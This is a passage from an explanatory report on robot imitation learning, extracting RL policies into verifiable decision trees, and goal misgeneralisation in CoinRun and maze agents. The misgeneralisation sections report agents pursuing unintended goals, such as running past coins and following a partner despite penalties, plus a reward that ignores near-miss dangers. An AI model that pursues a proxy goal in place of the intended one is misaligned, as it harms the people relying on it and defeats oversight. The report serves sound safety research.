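Physical Intelligence has since claimed, in *π0.7* (2026), that a single general model performs as well as models the company had tuned for individual tasks. The company also reports that a faster form of practice improved performance on precise tasks with a few hours of data.

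### Human takeover and the cost of rare accidents

A person who takes over the arms can prevent an accident and also shows the robot how to recover from a situation it actually got into. Taking over is more natural than labelling states, as in the original DAgger, but the person has to notice the mistake first. At 50 commands a second, the robot carries out 25 more commands during a reaction time of half a second. Amin and colleagues found that corrections became hard to give as the robot approached the expert's speed at folding T-shirts. Takeover may therefore work worst on the fastest robots, which can also do the most damage.

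The reward adds to this concern because it depends only on success and time. Dropping the portafilter or spilling coffee counts as a failure, but swinging an arm close to someone's face does not lower the reward if the coffee arrives on time.

The labels also discard the size of a loss. Suppose a quick swing of the arm saves time in 99 runs out of 100 but breaks a glass in the other, which counts as a failure. If the time saved is enough to pass the threshold, 99 swings get the label "positive" and one gets "negative", whether the penalty for failure is 500 points or 50,000. Training would favour the swing in both cases, which suggests that a larger penalty would not reliably make the robot more careful about rare accidents.

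Staying close to the data provides some protection, because the robot is unlikely to invent a completely new movement. Amin and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the robot depends on randomness and human corrections to discover better methods. The protection can weaken as training continues, because each round adds the robot's own behaviour to the data and can widen the range of familiar actions. High values of β can also push movements to the edge of that range and make them overly aggressive, so the researchers kept β moderate. Even a movement that was safe in every demonstration may be dangerous when a child is standing beside the table.

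A robot therefore needs safeguards that do not depend on the policy, such as a separate controller that limits speed and force. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of concepts and techniques, similarly considers learned world models useful for predicting risk but no substitute for independent safety mechanisms. It recommends that researchers report how often people intervened and how many safety incidents occurred. However, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in another survey called *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may lower costs, but withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe.

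### What a guarantee would require

Simchowitz and colleagues' result, described earlier, shows that a copying policy's small errors can grow exponentially. An engineer can rule this out by assuming that the robot corrects its deviations. Suppose that at every step the arm keeps at most 90 per cent of its existing distance from the demonstrated path, and that the policy adds an error of at most 1 millimetre. The distance can then never exceed

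1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 millimetres.

If the arm keeps a fraction c of its distance from the path at each step, and the policy adds at most e, the limit on that distance is e / (1 − c). If the limit is 10 millimetres and nothing breakable is that close to the path, the arm won't hit anything breakable.

The assumptions behind this bound are hard to establish. The 1-millimetre limit must hold everywhere within 10 millimetres of the path, but the cloning loss measures only the average error on the path itself. The arm must also correct deviations at every step, but a gripper that catches on the edge of a box may increase them, because a slight misalignment can jam it or tip the box over. Finally, the bound covers only the robot, so it fails if someone puts a glass on the path.

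Testing can also bound the accident rate, and it requires no model of the arm. If a robot completes 100 runs without an accident, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the accident rate is below about 3 per cent, because a robot with a 3 per cent rate would get through 100 runs only about 5 per cent of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs without an accident. This bound assumes that the runs are independent and that later use resembles the tests. The tests also have to be repeated after each round of practice, because practice changes the policy.

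### Signals that people can read

The value network is one of two parts of π∗0.6 whose output an engineer can inspect. Amin and colleagues plotted its predictions during a laundry run, and the predicted value fell when the left arm swung up and crumpled a folded shirt. In a failed run with a refrigerator, the plot marked the moment when the robot tipped over a water filter. An engineer could use such plots before training to find dangerous actions that would be labelled "positive". The plots explain how an action was rated in training but not why the policy chose it, because the value network is separate from the policy and does not run when the robot is at work.

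The other is a short text in which the policy writes its next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup", before generating movements that depend partly on these words. An engineer can therefore intervene as described at the start of the report, by replacing "cup" with "towel" and watching where the arm goes. If it still reaches for the cup, the text is a poor guide to what the robot will do. Reaching for the towel would show that the words influence the choice of object, but they don't specify how fast the arm will move or what it might hit on the way.

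Neither signal exposes the policy's internal activity, and Zeng and colleagues did not examine it to explain why their robots kept lining up the table leg. Instead, they changed the demonstrator's habits, trained new policies and checked whether the fault disappeared. This gives stronger evidence of a cause than a plausible interpretation of the network would, but it can only test causes that someone already suspects, and each test requires training a new policy.

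## A neural network rewritten as a decision tree

Imitation can also help people understand a policy when the demonstrator is a trained network and the learner is a model that people can read. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes one such method, VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. Each internal node of the tree compares one feature of the state, such as the speed of a ball, with a fixed number to determine which branch to follow. Each leaf, at the end of a branch, gives an action.

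The main aim was formal verification, proving mathematically that a policy has some property in every state within a given range. Tests cover only the states that come up. Proofs about large networks usually take far too long, but a tree divides the states into a limited number of regions that a program can check.

### Copying the decisions that matter

VIPER adapts DAgger, with the network as the expert:

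1. The network performs the task, and a computer records each state and the network's action in it.
2. The computer gives each recorded state a weight, which is larger when a bad action there would cost more.
3. It draws a training set from the record, choosing states in proportion to their weights.
4. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to this set.
5. The tree performs the task, and the network labels the states that the tree reaches. These join the record.
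6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, and the designers keep the tree that does best in a final check.

The weight is the gap between the value of the network's own action and the value of the worst action:

weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

In the cart-pole task, a policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Suppose the pole is tipping to the right, and pushing right is worth 10 while pushing left is worth only 2, a gap of 8. When the pole is almost upright and still, the two pushes might be worth 10 and 9.9, a gap of 0.1. VIPER then samples the first state 80 times as often as the second.

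If 10 states in a record of 1,000 have a gap of 8 and the rest have a gap of 0.1, the 10 critical states make up 1 per cent of the record but about 45 per cent of the weighted training set. Without the weights, a tree that was wrong in all 10 would still be 99 per cent accurate if it was right everywhere else. A small tree can't avoid every mistake, but the weights make it favour mistakes in states where they do little harm.

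When there are more than two actions, the weight can overstate the danger of a mistake. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 2, the weight is 8, the gap between the best and the worst, although choosing the second action instead of the first would lose only 0.1. Bastani and colleagues use the worst action because the tree-fitting algorithm needs a weight for each state before the tree has chosen an action.

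For networks that output action probabilities but no values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of Q, so the weight reflects how strongly the probabilities favor the network's chosen action. The probabilities can strongly favor one action even where the choice has little effect on reward, so these weights are probably a less accurate measure of how much the choice matters.

DAgger's bound on extra lost reward, ueT, depends on u, the most reward that a single mistake can lose in any state. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound that weights each error by the gap in the state where it occurs, so a learner that is accurate in the critical states gets a better guarantee. The proof requires a convex loss, which trees do not have, so the support for VIPER itself comes from experiments.

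### Perfect scores and a hidden fault

In Atari Pong, two players bounce a ball between paddles. The network had learned from game images, but the tree received seven numbers extracted from them, including the position and velocity of the ball. VIPER's tree had 769 nodes and won by the maximum 21 points, as the network did. A tree trained with unweighted DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. A VIPER tree with 127 nodes, about a sixth as many as the larger VIPER tree, won by 20 points.

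Bastani and colleagues had no exact model of Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree always wins. They wrote a simpler game, in which a wall replaces the opponent and the player only has to keep the ball from passing the paddle. A 31-node tree played it perfectly in tests.

The proof works for this game because the tree's rules are simple and, within any one region of states, the ball's next state is a linear function of its current one. A program can therefore write the tree and the game as a list of linear conditions. It adds the condition that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, heading down, and fails to head up again within 40 steps. A solver searches for numbers that satisfy all the conditions at once, and any solution describes a lost game. If no solution exists, the paddle always returns the ball. The ball then bounces off the top and the same argument applies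 again, so checking 40 steps covers games of any length.

The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not have this fault, so the copying had introduced it, and perfect test scores had not revealed it. The researchers added a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the problem region, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

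They also found that lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 removed the fault. NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, made the reviews public, and one reviewer asked why this was better than changing the policy. Lengthening the paddle seems a poor remedy in general, because it makes the task easier and leaves the bad decision in place.

### What the proofs cover

| Task | Nodes | What the proof establishes | Main assumptions |
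|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | At five randomly chosen states, small changes to the inputs do not change the action | None about the game |
| Simplified Pong | 31, plus the repair | The player never loses | No friction, perfect bounces, a minimum vertical speed, and a start in the upper half |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | The pole stays close to upright for the first ten steps | A linear approximation of the motion, and a start close to upright |
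| Cart-pole, standing still | 3 | The pole settles upright from any start within a small region | A polynomial approximation of the motion |

The Atari result shows that the tree acts consistently but not that it plays well, since a tree that always moved the paddle up would pass the same check in every state. Bastani and colleagues report that the check took under 3 seconds per state for the tree, and between 12 seconds and more than an hour for a network. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that these times were measured with very different software. When they used one tool on networks of different sizes, the smaller networks were much faster to verify, which supports using small policies but not trees in particular.

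The first cart-pole proof covers ten steps, a twentieth of a full test run. For the second, the researchers copied a conventional controller, which they had calculated from a model of the motion, because neither the network nor the tree copied from it reliably settled the pole upright. Both proofs apply to an approximation of the cart and pole that is very accurate for small angles, but the researchers did not calculate how much the remaining error could matter.

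The proofs also assume that the features are correct. If the software that locates the ball in the image makes an error, the tree acts on the wrong position and the guarantee no longer applies.

The NeurIPS reviewer who asked about the longer paddle also says that a full model of the environment is typically unavailable in real applications. Bastani and colleagues reply in their paper that engineers have such models for most real robots, including sophisticated walking ones. Both points can be true, because a good model of a robot's body does not predict what a person nearby will do.

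### Policies written as short programs

A program can express some rules more compactly than a tree. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) copied a neural network that drove in the racing simulator TORCS into short programs. They first wrote a template, called a sketch, that limited the programs to if-then choices between standard feedback controllers. These controllers respond to the size of an error, its recent total and how fast it is changing. A search then filled in the conditions and numbers to match the network's actions.

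As in DAgger, the network also labelled situations that the program reached. Without this step, or without the sketch, the search found no program within its 12-hour limit that could finish a lap.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration in three lines and uses only two of the 29 sensors. It aims for an engine-speed reading of 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line (the edge of the track is at 1), and 0.40 otherwise. The rule is easy to read, but its importance is hard to judge from the code. The car is probably seldom in such a narrow central band. On the easier training track, a program without if-then choices was only 0.04 seconds slower per lap.

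The programs were slower than the network, by 13 per cent on the easier track and 45 per cent on the harder one. But they finished all four tracks they had not trained on, while the network crashed on every one. Verma and colleagues attributed this to the programs' restricted form.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that slower driving was the reason. They trained new networks with a reward that put half as much weight on speed. On the easier training track, only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish, but 76 per cent of those also finished the first unseen track paired with it and 69 per cent finished the second. On the harder training track, 4 of 15 learned to finish, and all four also finished both unseen tracks. This is good evidence that the policies did not need to be programs to achieve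 the result, although the cautious networks often failed to learn even the training track.

Verma and colleagues also proved that their programs' acceleration command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03. They acknowledge that this is not very useful in TORCS, because the simulator already limits the command. They also proved that acceleration changes only by a limited amount when the engine speed is nearly steady, but neither property guarantees that the car stays on the track.

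### How much a person has to read

*Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019) claims that a person can understand a policy without watching it run if it is a tree of reasonable size with labelled features. VIPER's Pong tree, which has 769 nodes (384 comparisons and 385 leaves), shows how much this depends on size. If the tree were evenly balanced, a person could trace any one decision through about nine comparisons, but would have to read 385 rules to understand the whole policy.

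Kohler and colleagues measure these two burdens separately, without human readers. They translate each policy into step-by-step code, then record its size in bytes and how long it takes to choose an action. Across roughly 40,000 policies copied from networks, trees ran quickly, but their code could be longer to read than a small network's. No kind of policy was best on every task. A tree gave the best balance of score and simplicity in Pong, while a small network did in a moon-landing task. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where the state has 180 numbers, none of the simple policies reached the target score.

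Trees can be large because an ordinary node compares only one feature with a fixed number. To follow the ball in Pong, a player has to compare the ball's height with the paddle's, which a tree can only approximate with many of these tests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows a node to combine several features, so a single node can test whether the ball is above the paddle. This makes the tree shorter, but each node is harder to read.

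Designers can also limit the size directly. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling jobs, caps their depth at 4 because people find large programs hard to understand, even though deeper ones can perform better.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and remove branches that the policy rarely uses, as long as the average reward stays high enough. In a moon-landing task, they cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its average score fell from 237 to 206, still above the 200 that counts as solving the task, though scores varied widely between runs. They check the reward after each cut because some rarely used branches are crucial. An average over a limited number of runs could still fail to show the effect of removing a branch that prevents a very rare accident.

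A short tree is also unreadable if its features have no clear meaning. *ReShap* (2026) fits trees to features that a neural network computes from the agent's input. A reader learns very little from a node that tests whether feature 12 exceeds 0.3 unless someone can establish what feature 12 represents, which again requires interpreting the network.

### Whether people predict the agent better

Few of these studies asked people to use the trees. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) noted that the earlier work it discussed had not tested how far people found tree policies easier to interpret. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) found that researchers still routinely left people out of their evaluations or asked them only how confident they felt.

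*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports an early test in which fifteen people worked out by hand what cart-pole policies would do in five states. They were faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a network, and rated both as easier to interpret. The network had been greatly simplified, so the real one would have been harder still. But the test measured speed and opinion, and participants had the policy in front of them. They only had to follow it in given states, which is easier than knowing how an agent will behave over a whole run.

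*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) tested how well 231 people could predict the actions of a simulated car on a motorway. Participants watched short videos and chose the car's next actions from five options. People with a tree got an estimated average of about one more question right out of four than people with a text description. Yet people rated a simplified text as more useful than the tree, and those with little computing experience also predicted better with the simplified text, so the benefit of a tree depends on the reader. The trees in the study's dataset were at most four levels deep, so the result provides little evidence about trees with hundreds of leaves.

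A reader who can predict an agent's next action may still not know its goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to pursue four different goals in the game *Ms. Pac-Man*, including losing a life as fast as possible. They gave 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. People answered correctly 53 per cent of the time with videos of what the agent had done in similar situations, but only 22.5 per cent of the time with saliency maps. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. The study did not include trees, so we don't know whether they would do better, but it suggests that a reader's feeling of having understood a tree is weak evidence of understanding.

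### Deploying the tree or explaining the network

An engineer with a good tree can use it to control the agent, or keep the network in control and use the tree to explain it. If the tree is in control, Rudin's objection that an explanation simpler than the network must be wrong somewhere no longer applies. Proofs about the tree then hold for the policy the agent follows, and editing a node changes what the agent does.

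If the network stays in control, the objection still holds, and the tree's errors in predicting the network can add up. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), trees that copied agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task matched between 83 and 100 per cent of their actions, depending on the behaviour. If errors were independent, a tree with 83 per cent accuracy would predict ten actions in a row correctly only about 16 per cent of the time. A proof about the tree also doesn't carry over to the network. The simplified Pong tree had a fault that the network lacked, and Bastani and colleagues point out that the network might have had other faults that nobody could check for.

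A decision tree can even outperform the network it copies. In one of Ringer and Tokic's moon-landing tests, the tree scored 233 and the network scored 149. That is a reason to deploy the tree, but a tree that performs so differently cannot be a faithful account of the network.

On harder tasks, replacing the network with a tree can hurt performance. Ringer and Tokic's tree for a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898. Bastani and colleagues' tree came much closer on a version of the same task, scoring 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, too many for almost anyone to read.

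A tree meant for deployment also has to learn from the states it reaches itself. In the 2019 study with 15 participants, a tree that had learned only from a network's recorded runs scored 66 out of 500 on cart-pole.

Engineers can train a tree directly on reward instead of copying a network. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) does this, using a network only to estimate values during training. Such trees begin with soft tests, which send each state partly down both branches so that training can adjust them smoothly. Replacing these with yes-or-no tests can change the policy a lot. In the 2019 study, the conversion barely affected the cart-pole score, but the average score on a moon-landing task fell from 98 to −88. Engineers therefore have to test and verify the final tree rather than the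 soft version.

Deploying the tree makes most sense when a few meaningful measurements describe the task and a small tree performs about as well as the network. A robot that folds laundry from camera images is far from meeting these conditions. A tree fitted to its behaviour might still suggest a cause to test, for example that a clear table makes the arm speed up. An engineer could then put a cup on the table and see whether the arm slows down.

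## What CoinRun and maze agents had learned to pursue

Researchers use the video game CoinRun to test whether an agent can handle levels it has never seen. A program generates the levels, each with its own arrangement of platforms, pits and monsters. The agent starts at the left and has to reach a coin, which in the standard game is always at the far right, next to a wall. An agent that runs to coins therefore plays every standard level in much the same way as one that just runs right.

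In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the end. Only the coin earned points, 10 in all, so the reward was exactly what the designers wanted. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

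This is goal misgeneralisation, which differs from reward hacking in that the agent does badly on the reward it was trained on.

An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it quite often, so the fault is easy to underestimate. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the same number of levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins, where it collected the coin 59.1 per cent of the time. A program that only moved right, jumping at random, collected it 55.5 per cent of the time. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

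In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible as when it was visible. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced some agents.

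### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

An agent that fails in a new setting may have lost its skill, or it may be using its skill for the wrong purpose. Langosco and colleagues define the difference by comparing two explanations of a run. On the first, the agent was heading for some goal. On the second, it was following a fixed rule that maps what is in front of it to an action. The probability of the run under the first explanation is

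P(run | goal-directed) = Σ P(goal) × P(run | goal),

where the sum covers all the candidate goals. The second probability is the same sum over fixed rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the first probability is the higher of the two.

They tried this on runs in a small grid world. The calculation gave a probability of over 99.9 per cent that a run was goal-directed when the policy walked straight to where the goal used to be, and about 7 per cent when the policy wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The sums quickly become impossible to compute as the world grows.

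Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count it as capable if it could learn the task there with a little tuning. Their definition does not require the network to represent a goal, so under it, saying that a CoinRun agent pursues the right-hand end describes only the agent's behaviour.

A skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that has lost its skill. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training it often had a partner program that visited them correctly, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and scored far below a random policy. It kept following even though its input included the penalties it was receiving. When they turned its view upside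 down instead, it got stuck, and its score fell much less.

### How far the coin had to move

Misgeneralisation fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, although this gave the agent very little extra incentive to seek the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it 55 per cent of the time in those levels, it loses only about 0.9 per cent of the total reward (0.02 × 0.45).

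In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But a little variation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze. These agents still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers varied the cheese's position in training within a region around the corner, the agents continued to rely on location until that region was quite large.

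The 100,000 standard CoinRun levels already varied in almost everything except the coin's position. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with diverse training as a remedy is that designers have to anticipate which constant features of the training levels will later change.

### What a demonstrator would have shown

Recordings of a person playing standard CoinRun would not have shown whether the goal was to get the coin or reach the wall. The person runs right, jumps over the obstacles and takes the coin, and a cloned policy can match this perfectly without using the coin. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem because both goals predict the same runs, as with the robot and the door.

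The recordings are informative only if the coin lies elsewhere and the person goes out of their way to fetch it, for instance by climbing to a ledge or turning back. Even then, a clone might learn little from a few such recordings. Suppose 2 per cent of the recordings contain a detour, and the detour takes up a tenth of the steps in each of them. A clone that never makes the detour would mispredict only 0.2 per cent of all steps, so a developer who checked its accuracy would hardly notice.

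Shah and colleagues give a similar example with flights. Alice, who dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, twice chooses a non-stop night flight because every alternative has a stop. Her assistant looks for weights on the three features that explain both choices. Her true weights, −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night, explain them, but so do weights of 1, −5 and 2, under which she likes paying more and flying at night. If the assistant then has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight at a cost of 4 and a night flight at a cost of 9, its weights give 4 and 11, so it books the night flight. Alice's own weights give −4 and −12, so she would take the day flight. An earlier choice by Alice between two non-stop flights could have exposed the error.

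### Which goal an agent picks up

When several goals fit the training data, something other than the reward determines which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it seems to prefer colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and traced their preferences to how digital images store colour. Each image stores separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent trained to find a yellow line can detect it by its red or by its green. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. The training runs differed only in their random seed, the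 number that sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, one highly capable agent had a strong preference that none of the others shared. Even careful testing of one agent therefore doesn't show that a retrained agent will have the same goal.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' tasks, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

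A newer study suggests that such preferences follow some regularities. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach one coloured shape, or one and then another, and offered them 276 pairs of objects. They gave every object a score for each agent, with the difference between two scores determining the probability that the agent would reach one object before the other, as with the rewards of two clips in the Atari experiments. Scores fitted to some pairs predicted which object the agent more often reached first in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects they had never had to choose between in training. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Shape mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with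 the gem, so neither ranking looks like a general rule. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, but they have tested it only in these small mazes.

### Reading the value estimate

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent also estimated the value of its current state, and this estimate guided the policy's training. An engineer might hope to infer the agent's goal from this estimate. Across 950 images, it was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

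This would have been a useful warning, although it required images in which the coin and the end of the level were apart. The value estimate also pointed to the wrong goal, the end wall, when the policy had learned to run right. The estimate was highest when the agent stood just left of the wall, so an agent that pursued high value should have stayed there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached it.

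They also made saliency maps of the value estimate, in which the end wall stood out at least as strongly as the coin. They concluded that, judging from the maps alone, the wall seemed more important, but the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

### Maps as a source of suspicions

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues developed the blurring method described at the start of the report. They applied it at every fifth pixel in each direction and made separate maps for the policy and the value estimate, so an observer can compare what affects each.

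The game would never display a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may not show how it responds to real changes. Atrey and colleagues therefore edited the game itself. Besides their tests with the Breakout tunnel and the Amidar score, they checked an impression they had formed from watching saliency maps of Amidar, that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, distance and saliency were only weakly correlated for all five enemies, with coefficients of at most about 0.3 in size. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, even this weak correlation disappeared.

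They recommend stating in advance which object is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it and what behaviour should result, so that an experiment can prove the claim wrong. For CoinRun, the claim might be that the coin is salient because the agent has learned to recognise coins and steers towards them. On a standard level the coin is next to the wall, so a bright patch around both on a saliency map doesn't show that the agent is responding to the coin. Moving the coin can refute the claim in a few minutes. Researchers still apply saliency maps to CoinRun. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses them to compare five types of agent.

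### Blinding an agent to one hazard

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, looked inside a CoinRun network and then edited it to check their interpretation. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network's internal activity contributed to an output, such as the value estimate. They combined it with feature visualisation, which shows what a part responds to, for example by collecting the images that activate it most. With both methods, they could name a part after an object and find the moments when it contributed to the output.

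They then edited the network so that it no longer responded to chosen hazards, and recorded what made the edited agents fail. If they had labeled a part of the network correctly, an agent blinded to one hazard should run into that hazard more often and handle the others about as well as before. The pattern of failures supported their analysis. This is much stronger evidence than a map, because the researchers made a prediction that could have been wrong.

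Hilton and colleagues also propose a diversity hypothesis, that networks become easier to interpret as their training levels become more varied. This is plausibly because an agent can memorise a small number of levels but has to recognise objects to handle many. As evidence, they measured how interpretability relates to performance on new levels.

The hypothesis suggests that the network needs to recognise monsters and pits, because they appear in many different places, but may not learn to tell the coin from the end wall if the coin is always beside it. Feature visualisation could then mislead a researcher. Nearly every standard image of the end wall also contains a coin, so the images that most activate a wall detector would be full of coins, and the researcher might well name the detector "coin".

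A better test would have been to remove only the agent's ability to detect the coin. If it still finished standard levels as reliably as before, it was very unlikely to have been using the coin to navigate. Hiding the coin from the screen on standard levels would test the same thing without requiring access to the network. Either test would have worked without moving the coin, but someone would first have had to doubt that the agent was pursuing it.

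### Redirecting a maze agent from inside

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Alexander Turner, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent had trained in mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. The researchers collected about 5,000 new mazes in which the agent had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them.

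Three distances predicted whether the agent would go for the cheese 82.4 per cent of the time. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was near the corner, a short walk from the decision point, or close to that point in a straight line. The straight-line distance would not matter to an agent that only maximised reward, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues infer that the agent had at least two goals and that seeing cheese nearby tended to activate one of them.

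About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers looked at pictures of the grids and found 11 in which the high numbers followed the cheese around the maze. They tested these 11 by replacing their contents with values recorded in a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the decision point in 11 per cent of 200 cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. So these grids influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese.

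They then chose a square in the maze and set the number at the corresponding position in one grid to 5.5. The agent often walked towards that square and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps along the direct path to it. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this mean averaged 0.647 when they changed one grid and 0.695 when they changed all 11.

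These figures are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3 per cent of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the route to the top right-hand corner were harder to target. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

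They also recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the agent moved. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, and in most of the mazes they examined it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference had no effect. A similar edit for the corner attracted the agent there when added, but did not keep it away when subtracted.

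The experiments establish that the agent uses these grids to find cheese, but they would not have revealed that it misgeneralises. Mini and colleagues chose this network because they already knew that it did. An inspector who found 11 cheese-tracking grids in an untested agent, and could steer it with them, might have concluded that it had learned the intended goal. The behavioural test exposed the other 29 per cent of cases. The researchers also picked the grids by eye, tuned the size of their edits, and intervened mainly on one network. Other studies have used probes to look for an agent's plans.

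### Remedies without moving the coin in training

Armstrong and colleagues tested a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. Their agent trained on standard levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins without any reward. The method compared the new images with those from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each and chose the reward for getting the coin. The agent then trained on that reward for 100,000 steps.

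| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Both candidate rewards, averaged | 65.4% |
| Candidate reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

One answer from a person thus worked better than 200 million steps of standard training. A robot that is uncertain which reward to infer from demonstrations can use the same remedy, keeping several candidates and asking a person. The paper's subtitle claims to solve goal misgeneralisation, which seems too strong because the agent still misses the coin in 28 per cent of levels. The method also needs images from the new setting before it can detect that the two goals differ. Shah and colleagues warn that an agent that defers to people whenever its candidate goals conflict may ask too often to be useful.

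*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that minimises the agent's largest regret instead of maximising its average score. Regret is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 10,000. An agent that ignores the coin's position loses at most 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 points from its average score, which ordinary training might never correct. But its regret in such a level can be nearly 10, so training to minimise the largest regret would concentrate on that level. The paper proves that approximately maximising the average score allows goal misgeneralisation, while approximately minimising the largest expected regret does not. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest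 expected regret. These methods can also use only the levels that the designers' generator can produce, so they would not correct the fault if the generator always put the coin beside the wall.

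## Reading knowledge and plans in agents that play chess and Sokoban

A person can immediately see that a maze agent has walked past the cheese, but it is harder to judge an agent that plays better than any person, such as the strongest chess and Go programs.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and used no human games, yet it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Each game needs its own network, because one trained on chess cannot play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

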